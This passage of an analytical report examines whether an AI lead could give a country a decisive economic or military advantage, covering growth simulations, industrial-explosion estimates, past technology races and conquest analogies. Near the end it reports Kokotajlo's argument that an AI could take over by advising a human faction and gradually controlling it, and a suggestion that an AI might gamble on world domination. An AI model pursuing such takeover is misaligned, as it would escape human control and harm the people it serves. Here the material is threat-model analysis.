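|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Only 20 to 24 percent of runs converged, whatever the length of the head start. Whether a lead grows depends on the strength of the feedback, not on the length of the head start. A longer head start does make extreme outcomes more common, because the feedback acts on a larger gap.

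A leader that starts level with a follower has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to become 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. If the two countries have equal populations and the leader then spends a tenth of its income on hardware, its annual hardware spending is ten times the follower's total annual output.

In the remaining runs, between 16 and 38 percent depending on the settings, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold. By year 20, the leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's. These runs still count as decisive economic advantages by Sytsma's definition, but "decisive" fits the 100-fold cases much better, because a follower that is so close after two decades has had plenty of time to respond.

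Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-improving technology. Of the other 82, reinvestment in hardware drove 80 and the flywheel alone drove two. Flywheels were rare because growing deployment usually ran into the hardware limit first. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improving technology took only three years.

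### When the follower responds late

Sytsma then tested whether a follower that acted late could still prevent a 100-fold gap. He reran each of these runs, changing the model's terms from the moment the leader's income reached five times the follower's.

Under what he calls full-stack denial, the follower slows the leader's technology and limits its hardware, for example by restricting advanced chips and other supplies. Under ecosystem containment, the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

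| Response | With self-improving technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving technology and 6.9 years without it. The figures without self-improving technology come from only about 80 runs, so they are less precise than they look.

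Denial failed against self-improving technology partly because Sytsma assumed it would have a small effect. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx could be as high as 0.5. It therefore makes λx negative for only about 12 percent of the positive values he sampled, those below 0.06. A policy that reduced the feedback more might work much better. But a follower with a fifth of the leader's income may not be able to impose even the policies in the simulation, unless it controls something the leader needs.

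Acting earlier helped. With self-improving technology, strong denial that began early enough prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps. But the published results only partly support the conclusion in Sytsma's summary that weak early action works better than strong late action. At a fivefold gap without self-improving technology, moving from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate, and strong denial was only slightly less effective when it started somewhat later. A follower facing a hardware moat may therefore do better to prepare a strong response than to rush out a weak one.

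### How the assumptions shape the results

The shares in these simulations depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 percent of that range is positive (0.50 ÷ 0.80). In most runs, therefore, the technology lead reinforces itself by assumption. All of those runs diverge, because no other term in the model can reverse such a lead.

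About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λx, and roughly 78 percent of these reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only about 5.5 percent did, and more than half converged. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but sees only a 10 percent chance that λx is positive should expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time. If that chance is 25 percent, the gap should occur about 24 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent across all of Sytsma's runs.

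A positive λx also requires more than an intelligence explosion. Its value depends on both the leader's self-improvement and the follower's copying, so if rivals copy quickly enough, it can be negative even while automated research accelerates. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage, but this is true only because he uses "intelligence explosion" for cases in which self-improvement has already outpaced copying.

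The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma started from software progress that doubles efficiency every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and assumed that automation would make it four times as fast, an increase of 3 × 1.4. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53. But 0.53 is a constant rate of growth in the gap, whereas λx makes growth proportional to the gap's current size. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

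High values of λx produce impossible results if the model runs for long enough. With λx at 0.50, a 10 percent technology lead would grow within 20 years to a ratio more than 900 digits long. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the lead would stop growing at some very large but finite size. The model is therefore more useful for showing when a lead starts to grow than for showing how large it would get.

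There is no evidence yet for the values of β and ρ, so Sytsma drew both from the full range between 0 and 1. This makes a strong flywheel very common. Even with the fastest catch-up in his ranges, λx·λz is only 0.108, and β·ρ exceeds that about 65 percent of the time. So when a lead shrank in the simulations, the hardware limit was probably the usual reason.

Faster copying would also change the results. At Sytsma's fastest rate, the technology gap halves in 2.3 years. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower closes about 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader, which would halve the gap in six and a half months. At that rate, λx would be about −1.28. In the flywheel example, the right side of the hardware condition would rise from 0.02 to 0.128, above the 0.09 on the left, so the lead would shrink once hardware was scarce.

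This rate comes from a scenario in which a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped; Gan did not measure it. The comparison is also rough because the two models measure technology differently. It still shows that one of Sytsma's clearest examples of a growing lead depends on how quickly rivals can copy. Open-weight developers are about three months behind, but we can't infer from this lag how fast copying alone would close the gap, because the leader keeps moving.

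### Replacing human labor

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so adding AI workers always raises output just as adding people would. By contrast, the model in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) treats every task as essential, so an economy can have unlimited output from most tasks and still be held back by the few that people do slowly.

In the model, calibrated to American data, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The explosion happens only when machines can do every task.

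An AGI that could also control capable robots might do those last tasks, in which case Sytsma's assumption would be reasonable. An AGI limited to intellectual work would leave many physical tasks to people, so its owner could have an enormous amount of machine intelligence but much less extra income to spend on hardware.

Sytsma tests the assumption in an appendix and concludes that imperfect substitution would not necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage. But he tests only cases where the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is above 1. When it is below 1, both are necessary for production. Suppose AI already supplies nine times as much labor as people do. By the appendix's formula, 1 percent more AI adds 0.9 percent to a country's effective labor if AI and people are perfect substitutes, and 0.75 percent if the elasticity is 2. If the formula also holds at an elasticity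 of 0.5, the gain is only 0.1 percent, and it shrinks further as the country adds more AI. In that case, a deployment lead would add little to income, and both the flywheel and the hardware moat would be much weaker.

### Two economies in a world of many

The model includes only two economies, which do not trade with each other. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers the effect of trade. If larger economies grow faster once AI can replace labor, the largest country eventually outgrows every other individual country. But countries that trade with one another grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc three times its size and grow faster.

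A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already produce that much. The United States might also reach that share alone, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

Forethought considers the spread of technology the strongest objection. The leading country's AI companies would earn the most by selling to foreign firms, which own most of the world's factories and employ most of its workers. For example, American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots, but the robots would then be in Germany. To stop this, the leading country's government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies.

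In Sytsma's model, the leader's extra income pays only for its own hardware. Trade could let other countries keep part of that income and build their own hardware. But open markets do not always help poorer countries catch up. In *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022) modelled what happens to rich and developing countries as robots get better at replacing workers. Rich countries gained more because they already used more robots, and if investors could move their money freely, it flowed from poor countries to rich ones.

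### Accidents and loss of control

Sytsma also assumes that AI works as its operators intend and stays under their control. This assumption favours the leader, which deploys the most AI and would probably suffer most from its failures. If accidents cost the leader more than it earned from wider deployment, a deployment lead would lower its income and leave it less to spend on hardware.

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could compound into a decisive competitive edge. A follower with weaker AI but better safeguards might then narrow the gap, which cannot happen in Sytsma's model.

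The risk of catastrophe could also change what the leader wants. In Gan's model, every month of development carries such a risk, which rises as AI becomes more capable and falls with safety research. One scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed. If the real risk is anywhere near that high, both countries could gain from pausing together, provided each could detect cheating in time to respond. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding misuse and misaligned AI to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation. The leader in Sytsma's model has no such reason to slow down, because the only risk it faces is losing its lead.

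## How fast machine intelligence becomes physical technology

After an AI designs a better battery, a company still has to obtain the materials, build and test prototypes, fix whatever fails and set up a factory. Many products then need a regulator's approval. In the United States, a new drug often takes 12 to 15 years to get from research to approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026). Paperwork causes some of the delay. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists legal agreements between universities, approvals to use protected genomic data and visas for trainees, each of which can take months or longer.

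### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They distinguish a technology explosion, in which new ideas and inventions arrive much faster, from an industrial explosion, in which the physical economy of factories, machines and power plants grows much faster. An industrial explosion requires machines that can replace human workers, but a technology explosion could happen while people still build everything.

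One argument for a technology explosion starts with how fast research effort grows. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets about 10 times as efficient each year and the amount of hardware for running models grows 2.5-fold. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the world's research. Once AI does as much research as people, total effort grows almost as fast as AI effort.

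MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much research effort it would take to make a century of technological progress in a decade. They use the same kind of growth model that economists apply to AI software, with values for the whole economy (λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4). Because λ/β is only about 0.3, technology as a whole does not keep accelerating unless research effort keeps growing. Making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times the effort (10^(1/0.75)). Ideas also get harder to find, so effort must then grow by 40 percent a year to hold that pace, which is another 29-fold over ten years. Multiplied together, the two increases come to roughly 600-fold.

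In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort. Over ten years it grows by a factor of about 10 million, which in the model is enough for more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's basic model leaves out laboratories, so they also try a version in which thinking contributes 70 percent of research and physical work and equipment contribute 30 percent. If the physical part does not grow, the required growth in thinking rises from 600-fold to about 7,400-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is only a thousandth of the growth in their conservative scenario.

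The result depends on assuming that more thinking always helps, however few laboratories there are. In a footnote, they consider a less favourable formula that the economist Phil Trammell suggested, in which AI does the easily divided work first and each further doubling of effort adds the same small amount to the pace. A 10-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that with this formula "the case no longer seems clear".

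### The limit set by steps that take a fixed time

Suppose a five-year project includes one year of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes a year, so it is only five times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science. If a share k of a project's time cannot be shortened and the rest becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ (k + (1 − k)/s) times as fast. However large s gets, the speedup never exceeds 1/k.

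| Share of time that cannot be shortened | Speedup if the rest is 100 times as fast | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |

Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold speedup. If every project kept its present steps, the steps that cannot be shortened could take up at most 10 percent of the time projects take now. Some industries look far from meeting that condition. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that AI can address perhaps 30 percent of what slows down aviation, where airlines would also have to retrain pilots and replace very expensive fleets. Even perfect AI would then speed up the industry only about 1.4 times.

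Amdahl's law limits how quickly one project can finish, but not how many projects can run at once. A developer with enough laboratories could test a hundred designs in parallel and keep the best. Parallel testing helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and running a hundred experiments at once takes a hundred times as much equipment as running one.

Money can also speed up some of the remaining steps. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models a laboratory that can move a fixed budget between tasks. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for 80 percent of spending, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other 20 percent. Progress then becomes 25 times as fast, compared with five times if the money could not be moved. The laboratory can use the extra money to hire more technicians,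 but this does not speed up biological processes such as tumour growth.

In Jones' examples, the speedup depends heavily on the share of work that AI takes over. He assumes that machines already account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at their tasks. Progress then becomes at most four times as fast if AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks people do now, and at most 225 times as fast if it takes over 90 percent. The gains are smaller if laboratory equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators does not improve along with AI.

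These figures rest on the assumption that strong performance on one task does little to make up for weak performance on another. Jones bases it on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study compared combinations of people, not of people and machines. He also gives an example from economics, his own field, where a computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field has not advanced at anything like that rate.

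Much of the disagreement about whether AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade is over whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's main model, enough thinking can make up for any shortage, whereas in Jones' model it can do so only if AI can also take over the tasks that are holding research back.

### Needing fewer experiments

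AI could make many experiments unnecessary, even if it doesn't shorten each one. Suppose the year of waiting in the five-year project is spent on ten consecutive rounds of testing. If better theory lets AI find a working design in two rounds, the waiting time falls from a year to about ten weeks, and the maximum speedup rises from 5 times to 25 times.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reduce the need for experiments by reusing old data and running simulations. When an experiment is unavoidable, it could be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing it and analysing its results. Developers would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories, staffed first by people following AI instructions and later by robots.

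They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so even if medicine and particle physics stood still, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could amount to a century's worth. This reply is less convincing when applied to technological leads, since a century of progress in pure mathematics would not give a country aircraft a century more advanced.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search by Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two drugs from his own reading and experience, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, while two of the AI's three blocked fibrosis and promoted regeneration. If AI consistently picked better candidates, laboratories would need fewer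 tests. But five drugs are too few to show that it does, and the company that built the system chose the example.

In another case, Co-Scientist took two days to suggest how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance, a question that a team at Imperial College London had worked on for most of a decade. Its top-ranked suggestion matched the team's unpublished explanation. Having the suggestion earlier might have saved the team years, but only the experiments they had already done showed that it was correct.

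Simulations also need data before they can replace experiments. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, mainly at the Medical University of Vienna, note in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) that cell behaviour is hard to predict without extensive measurements of how cells respond to changes. In biology, AI may therefore need data from many experiments before it can reduce the need for further ones.

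### Which fields have sped up most

AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the result. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems, and Google DeepMind's Aletheia system had the best result, solving six within the one-week limit. AI has also advanced quickly in software, as the two-week port of a large program showed. Mathematicians now worry about "proof indigestion", because AI may produce results faster than people can review them. But a developer that only wants to use a result can rely on a computer-checked proof before anyone fully understands it.

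Chip design is partly software, but the evidence for a large speedup is thinner. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system has helped design Google's next generation of AI chips. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) shows why writing designs faster may not shorten chip projects much. In a hypothetical project where writing the design takes 20 percent of the time, an AI that does it 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast. Even if the AI wrote the design instantly, the project would be only 1.25 times as fast. An AI that also sped up debugging and checking would help much more, although someone would still have to manufacture the chips.

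For laboratory work, Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications. One robotic system made 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours by hand, a speedup of 1.7. Another did 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person, who would need an estimated half-day for each. This was partly because the system handled 16 samples at once. A protein engineering system took six months, including shipping delays, to finish a project that would normally take six to twelve. Its developers thought running it continuously could cut the time to one or two weeks.

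The largest speedups often come from a single task under favourable conditions. Ryu's *Toward accelerating DMT cycle with AI* gives an example: designing a protein took ten minutes, while one round of finding and screening small antibodies takes two to three weeks even with a fast method. Cutting the design time to one minute would make no practical difference.

Hebenstreit and colleagues then modelled a typical three-year biomedical project, with 24 months of mostly mental work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are biological processes that cannot be shortened without changing the experiment, so the project must take at least three months. If AI makes the mental work 100 times as fast, the project takes 12.2 months. If robots also make the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast, it takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup.

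Eight senior biomedical researchers compared these assumptions with projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. Seven thought the assumed speedup for running experiments was too high, and seven said the same about generating hypotheses. They were more open to large gains in administrative work such as ethics approval. All eight thought the time scientists need to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit. The survey is small, and experts in current methods may underestimate what very different methods could do.

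Drug development shows how a large speedup in one stage can produce a much smaller speedup overall. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that reported using AI to find a drug candidate for lung fibrosis in 18 months instead of the usual five to six years. If AI saved about four years on every drug and the later stages took as long as they do now, the time to approval would fall from 12–15 years to about 8–11. The early stage would be more than three times as fast, but the whole process would be only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

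### Factories that build factories

A finished design is of limited use until someone can manufacture the product in quantity. Today, building and running more machines takes more workers, so the supply of workers limits how fast industry can grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this limit would disappear if AI-controlled robots could do almost all skilled physical work. The robots could mine materials, make parts, and build both more robots and the factories that produce them.

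Growth would then depend on how quickly the machines can copy themselves. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, an automated factory takes two years to build another, and three quarters of factories do this while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. In another example, a $100,000 robot works around the clock, produces $250,000 of value a year and costs $25,000 a year to run. It pays for itself in under six months, so the number of robots could double in about that time if all the income went into more robots and factories could build them fast enough.

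MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, think peak growth might be faster still, with doubling times of days or weeks. Fruit flies can double their combined weight in less than a week, which shows that complex physical systems can copy themselves quickly but is weak evidence that anyone could build an industry that does. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson also discuss the case for weekly doubling and describe three phases: people working under AI direction, machines that reproduce without people, and manufacturing that is precise down to the atom.

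Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one needs. From these he calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested all its output but used only 2017 production methods. In the technical version, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, he notes that his result of about a year agrees with several earlier estimates, including one by Davidson and Hadshar.

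| Estimate | Assumptions | Time for output or machines to double |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Factories take two years to copy themselves, and 75% do so | 2.5 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Robots pay for more robots | About 6 months |
| Binder | Full automation, all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| Binder | The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Binder | Half of output reinvested | 20 months |

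Growth would start much more slowly, because today's economy has few robots and the wrong mix of factories. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, he models an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes while the rest of the economy also invests in it. If the sector starts from nothing, it matches the existing economy after

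t = (1/g) · ln(1 + gκ/s)

where g is the automated sector's growth rate, κ is how many years of output its capital is worth, and s is the share of existing output that the economy invests in it each year. Suppose g is 0.7, so the sector by itself would double about once a year, and κ is 3. The first doubling of total output then takes about 4.4 years if the economy invests 10 percent of its output, and 3 years if it invests 30 percent.

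Some readers of Binder's technical version thought that advanced chips could slow this down, because chip production is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, though he had not studied them in detail. He is less worried about a few jobs that only people can do. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. Running out of cheap oil would matter more, and a switch to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

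A head start that lasts years gives a country a large advantage in a doubling economy. Binder points out that if production doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production. A three-month head start, similar to the recent gap between the best closed and open-weight models, would mean only 19 percent more (2^0.25). A country with half its rival's industry would need a one-year head start just to match it.

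A country that was behind in AI could still expand its industry faster than the leader if it built factories more quickly and its AI was good enough to run them. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

### Military technologies that are mostly software

A leader could use some military technologies long before it had new factories. Cyberattacks are the clearest example, because the finished product is code and developers can practise on copies of real software. According to Binder, AI hacking ability was already strong enough in 2026 that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. But an attacker may not know how a rival's private network works, and the rival may notice attempts to find out.

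Codebreaking, intelligence analysis and war planning are also mostly software work. AI could search intercepted messages and satellite images far faster than people, but it could not find information that sensors had not recorded. Better control software could make existing drones more accurate and let them work together. The gain would depend on how many drones a country already had and how well the software worked outside simulations.

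Missile defence and submarine detection depend much more on hardware. AI might design better interceptors or get more information from existing sonar, but a country would still have to build and install enough equipment, then test it under realistic conditions. Biological weapons fall somewhere in between, since AI can help with design, but growing and testing organisms in a laboratory takes time.

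A sudden lead in AI would probably show up first in computer networks and in better use of existing weapons. Binder stresses that military power still depends on industrial capacity, and a leader in AI with few drones or missiles would have little hardware for its better software to improve.

### Measuring the physical limit

To measure how much the physical limit slows projects, researchers could give some laboratories much more AI than comparable ones with the same equipment and budgets, then time projects from the first idea to a working product. If the extra AI saved only a little time, experiments or approvals would probably be the main constraint. Jones' model would look too pessimistic if the laboratories with more AI finished many times sooner.

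*AI's most important number has never been measured* argues that published estimates of the human share of office work describe current habits, not the minimum the work requires. Recording how people in laboratories spend their time now would have the same problem. Researchers could also repeat completed projects with AI and see which steps they could drop, run in parallel or replace with simulation.

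Researchers could count how many rounds of experiments it takes to find one design that works. If that number fell with each generation of AI, better theory would be replacing experiments. If AI only produced more candidates and the number of tests per success stayed the same, laboratories would have to grow to test them all. For drugs, it would help to know whether AI-designed candidates pass human trials more often than others, since failures at that stage waste years.

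The most useful figure for tracking an industrial explosion would be the human labor needed to make each additional robot, including the labor to supply parts and build factories. If that figure fell toward zero while robot production kept doubling, human labor would no longer limit growth. A country could have excellent AI and many robot designs but still have to wait for workers to build the robots if the figure stayed high.

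## How large a lead has to be to be decisive

A leader that used better AI to build better weapons would still have to overcome the weapons its rivals already had. Several countries have led in an important military technology, but none has gone on to rule the world.

### Past technology races

The runners-up in Bostrom's historical examples were usually a few months to a few years behind. Four races between the United States and the Soviet Union, dated by first test or flight, show the range.

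| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

The length of each lag depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet bomb of 1953 had a less powerful design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable design until 1955. The first American in space flew for only 15 minutes, and John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth, did so ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

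If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, a five-month lead would cover as much progress as the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. The American nuclear monopoly therefore gives some idea of how much of an advantage such a lead would give.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, its advantage lasted until the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union at first had no practical way to deliver its own bombs. Both governments knew the advantage was temporary. Some senior American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it ended, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, rejected such a war because of the number of people it would kill.

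The United States might not have won a war against the Soviet Union with its early atomic bombs. In Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once and building more bombs before the Soviet Union could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its factories, to Germany. American bombers would have had to get past strong air defences, and the Soviet army might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948, which supports the second view.

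American leaders also had political reasons not to attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that these leaders doubted the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

The United States' four-year lead in nuclear weapons, the most destructive ever made, was not clearly enough to dominate another large country. Because it is uncertain whether the United States could have dominated the Soviet Union or was willing to try, we cannot infer from this case what a country would do with an advantage that was certain to work.

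An AI acting on its own might be more willing to gamble than a government. Another member of Grace's group pointed out that the United States would probably have refused a plan with a 50 percent chance of world domination and a 50 percent chance of destruction, but that an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

Countries may also be less reluctant to use AI than nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that strong norms discourage countries from using nuclear weapons but not from using superintelligence against their neighbours. However, the norm against nuclear weapons had hardly formed in the late 1940s, and the United States still did not attack.

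### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, it compares the advantage a country would have if it alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

Kokotajlo used the same history to argue that even a modest advantage might be enough. He wanted to answer people who thought that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he described three conquests by very small forces:

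- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By 1521 he and his allies had defeated the Aztec empire of several million people.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor, took him hostage and ruled through him and later puppets.
- Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

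Kokotajlo credits these victories to technology combined with "strategic and diplomatic cunning", but does not estimate how much each contributed. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. When a reader emphasised technology, he agreed it was the main factor.

Matthew Barnett, another reader, thought disease was more important than either. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. He also pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

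Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that Cortés had already made his most important alliance by the time smallpox reached the Aztecs. Even if disease had cut the American empires' strength by 90 percent, he argued, a small force would still have conquered a region 1,000 times its size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett thought a society that loses 90 percent of its people loses far more than 90 percent of its power, because its government and army stop working. Kokotajlo later read three histories of the conquests and kept his conclusion.

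A military historian quoted in the same discussion disputes that the technological advantage was modest. He thinks indigenous American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia. Horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations would each probably have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage, and even a Roman legion would have had many of the same strengths. He adds that no other ships in the Indian Ocean could beat Portuguese warships. If he is right, these conquests show that a very large lead can make up for very small numbers, but they don't show that a small lead can.

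The conquistadors also had many local allies. About 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault on the Aztec capital, alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing new allies for the next battle. On this account, an AI would not need its own army if it could advise one human faction, help that faction win and gradually take control of it.

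Winning battles does not guarantee lasting control. After defeating the Aztecs, the Spanish at first left local rulers in place, and they took a very long time to govern Mexico directly. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. The Aztecs and Incas had no way to strike back at Spain itself, whereas several of today's countries could destroy an attacker's cities within an hour.

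### Rivals that are only slightly behind

An AI developer's closest rivals will probably have AI much like its own, whereas Aztec warriors faced weapons unlike anything they had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there may be no level of capability at which AI will dominate everything weaker, including AI just one level below it. People who want their country to race to AGI often seem to assume that there is. Each step on the paper's numbered scale of capability might bring only a modest advantage, so a decisive lead might require a gap as wide as the one between levels 15 and 30.

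Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a leader may struggle to gain a decisive lead. Military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics is advancing too slowly to produce them quickly. It may also be harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Finally, a capable state could steal the leader's model. They rate AI companies' computer security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by such a state. They think reaching level 4 would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

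Leopold Aschenbrenner, cited earlier for his claim that a few months could be decisive, expects a much larger advantage. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The nuclear monopoly did not lead to world domination, so this comparison alone does not prove his point. But in passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he also predicts that the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents" and that the leader could destroy a rival's military power without many casualties.

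These positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the leader normally gains one level a month, so a three-month lead equals three levels. If an intelligence explosion raises its pace to five levels a month, the same lead equals 15 levels, as large as the gap in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example. Aschenbrenner expects such an explosion, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader could protect its models and keep control of its AI during one.

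They also use made-up payoffs to show how the size of the necessary lead affects the decision to race. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the other gets 0, and the racer gets 4 if winning is likely to bring world domination but only 3 if domination is doubtful. They conclude that with the lower payoff, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still never does worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices bring 3, and if the rival races, racing brings 1 while holding back brings 0. Their argument for restraint therefore depends heavily on the separate claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

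### The test posed by nuclear weapons

A country with a secure second strike can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about the subject in *Foreign Affairs*, argue that even a country far ahead in AI can't fully impose its will on rivals that keep this ability. Winter-Levy gives the example of Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited influence over Russia on matters Russia cares about enough, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war.

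Lalwani describes three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry orders to launch them, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

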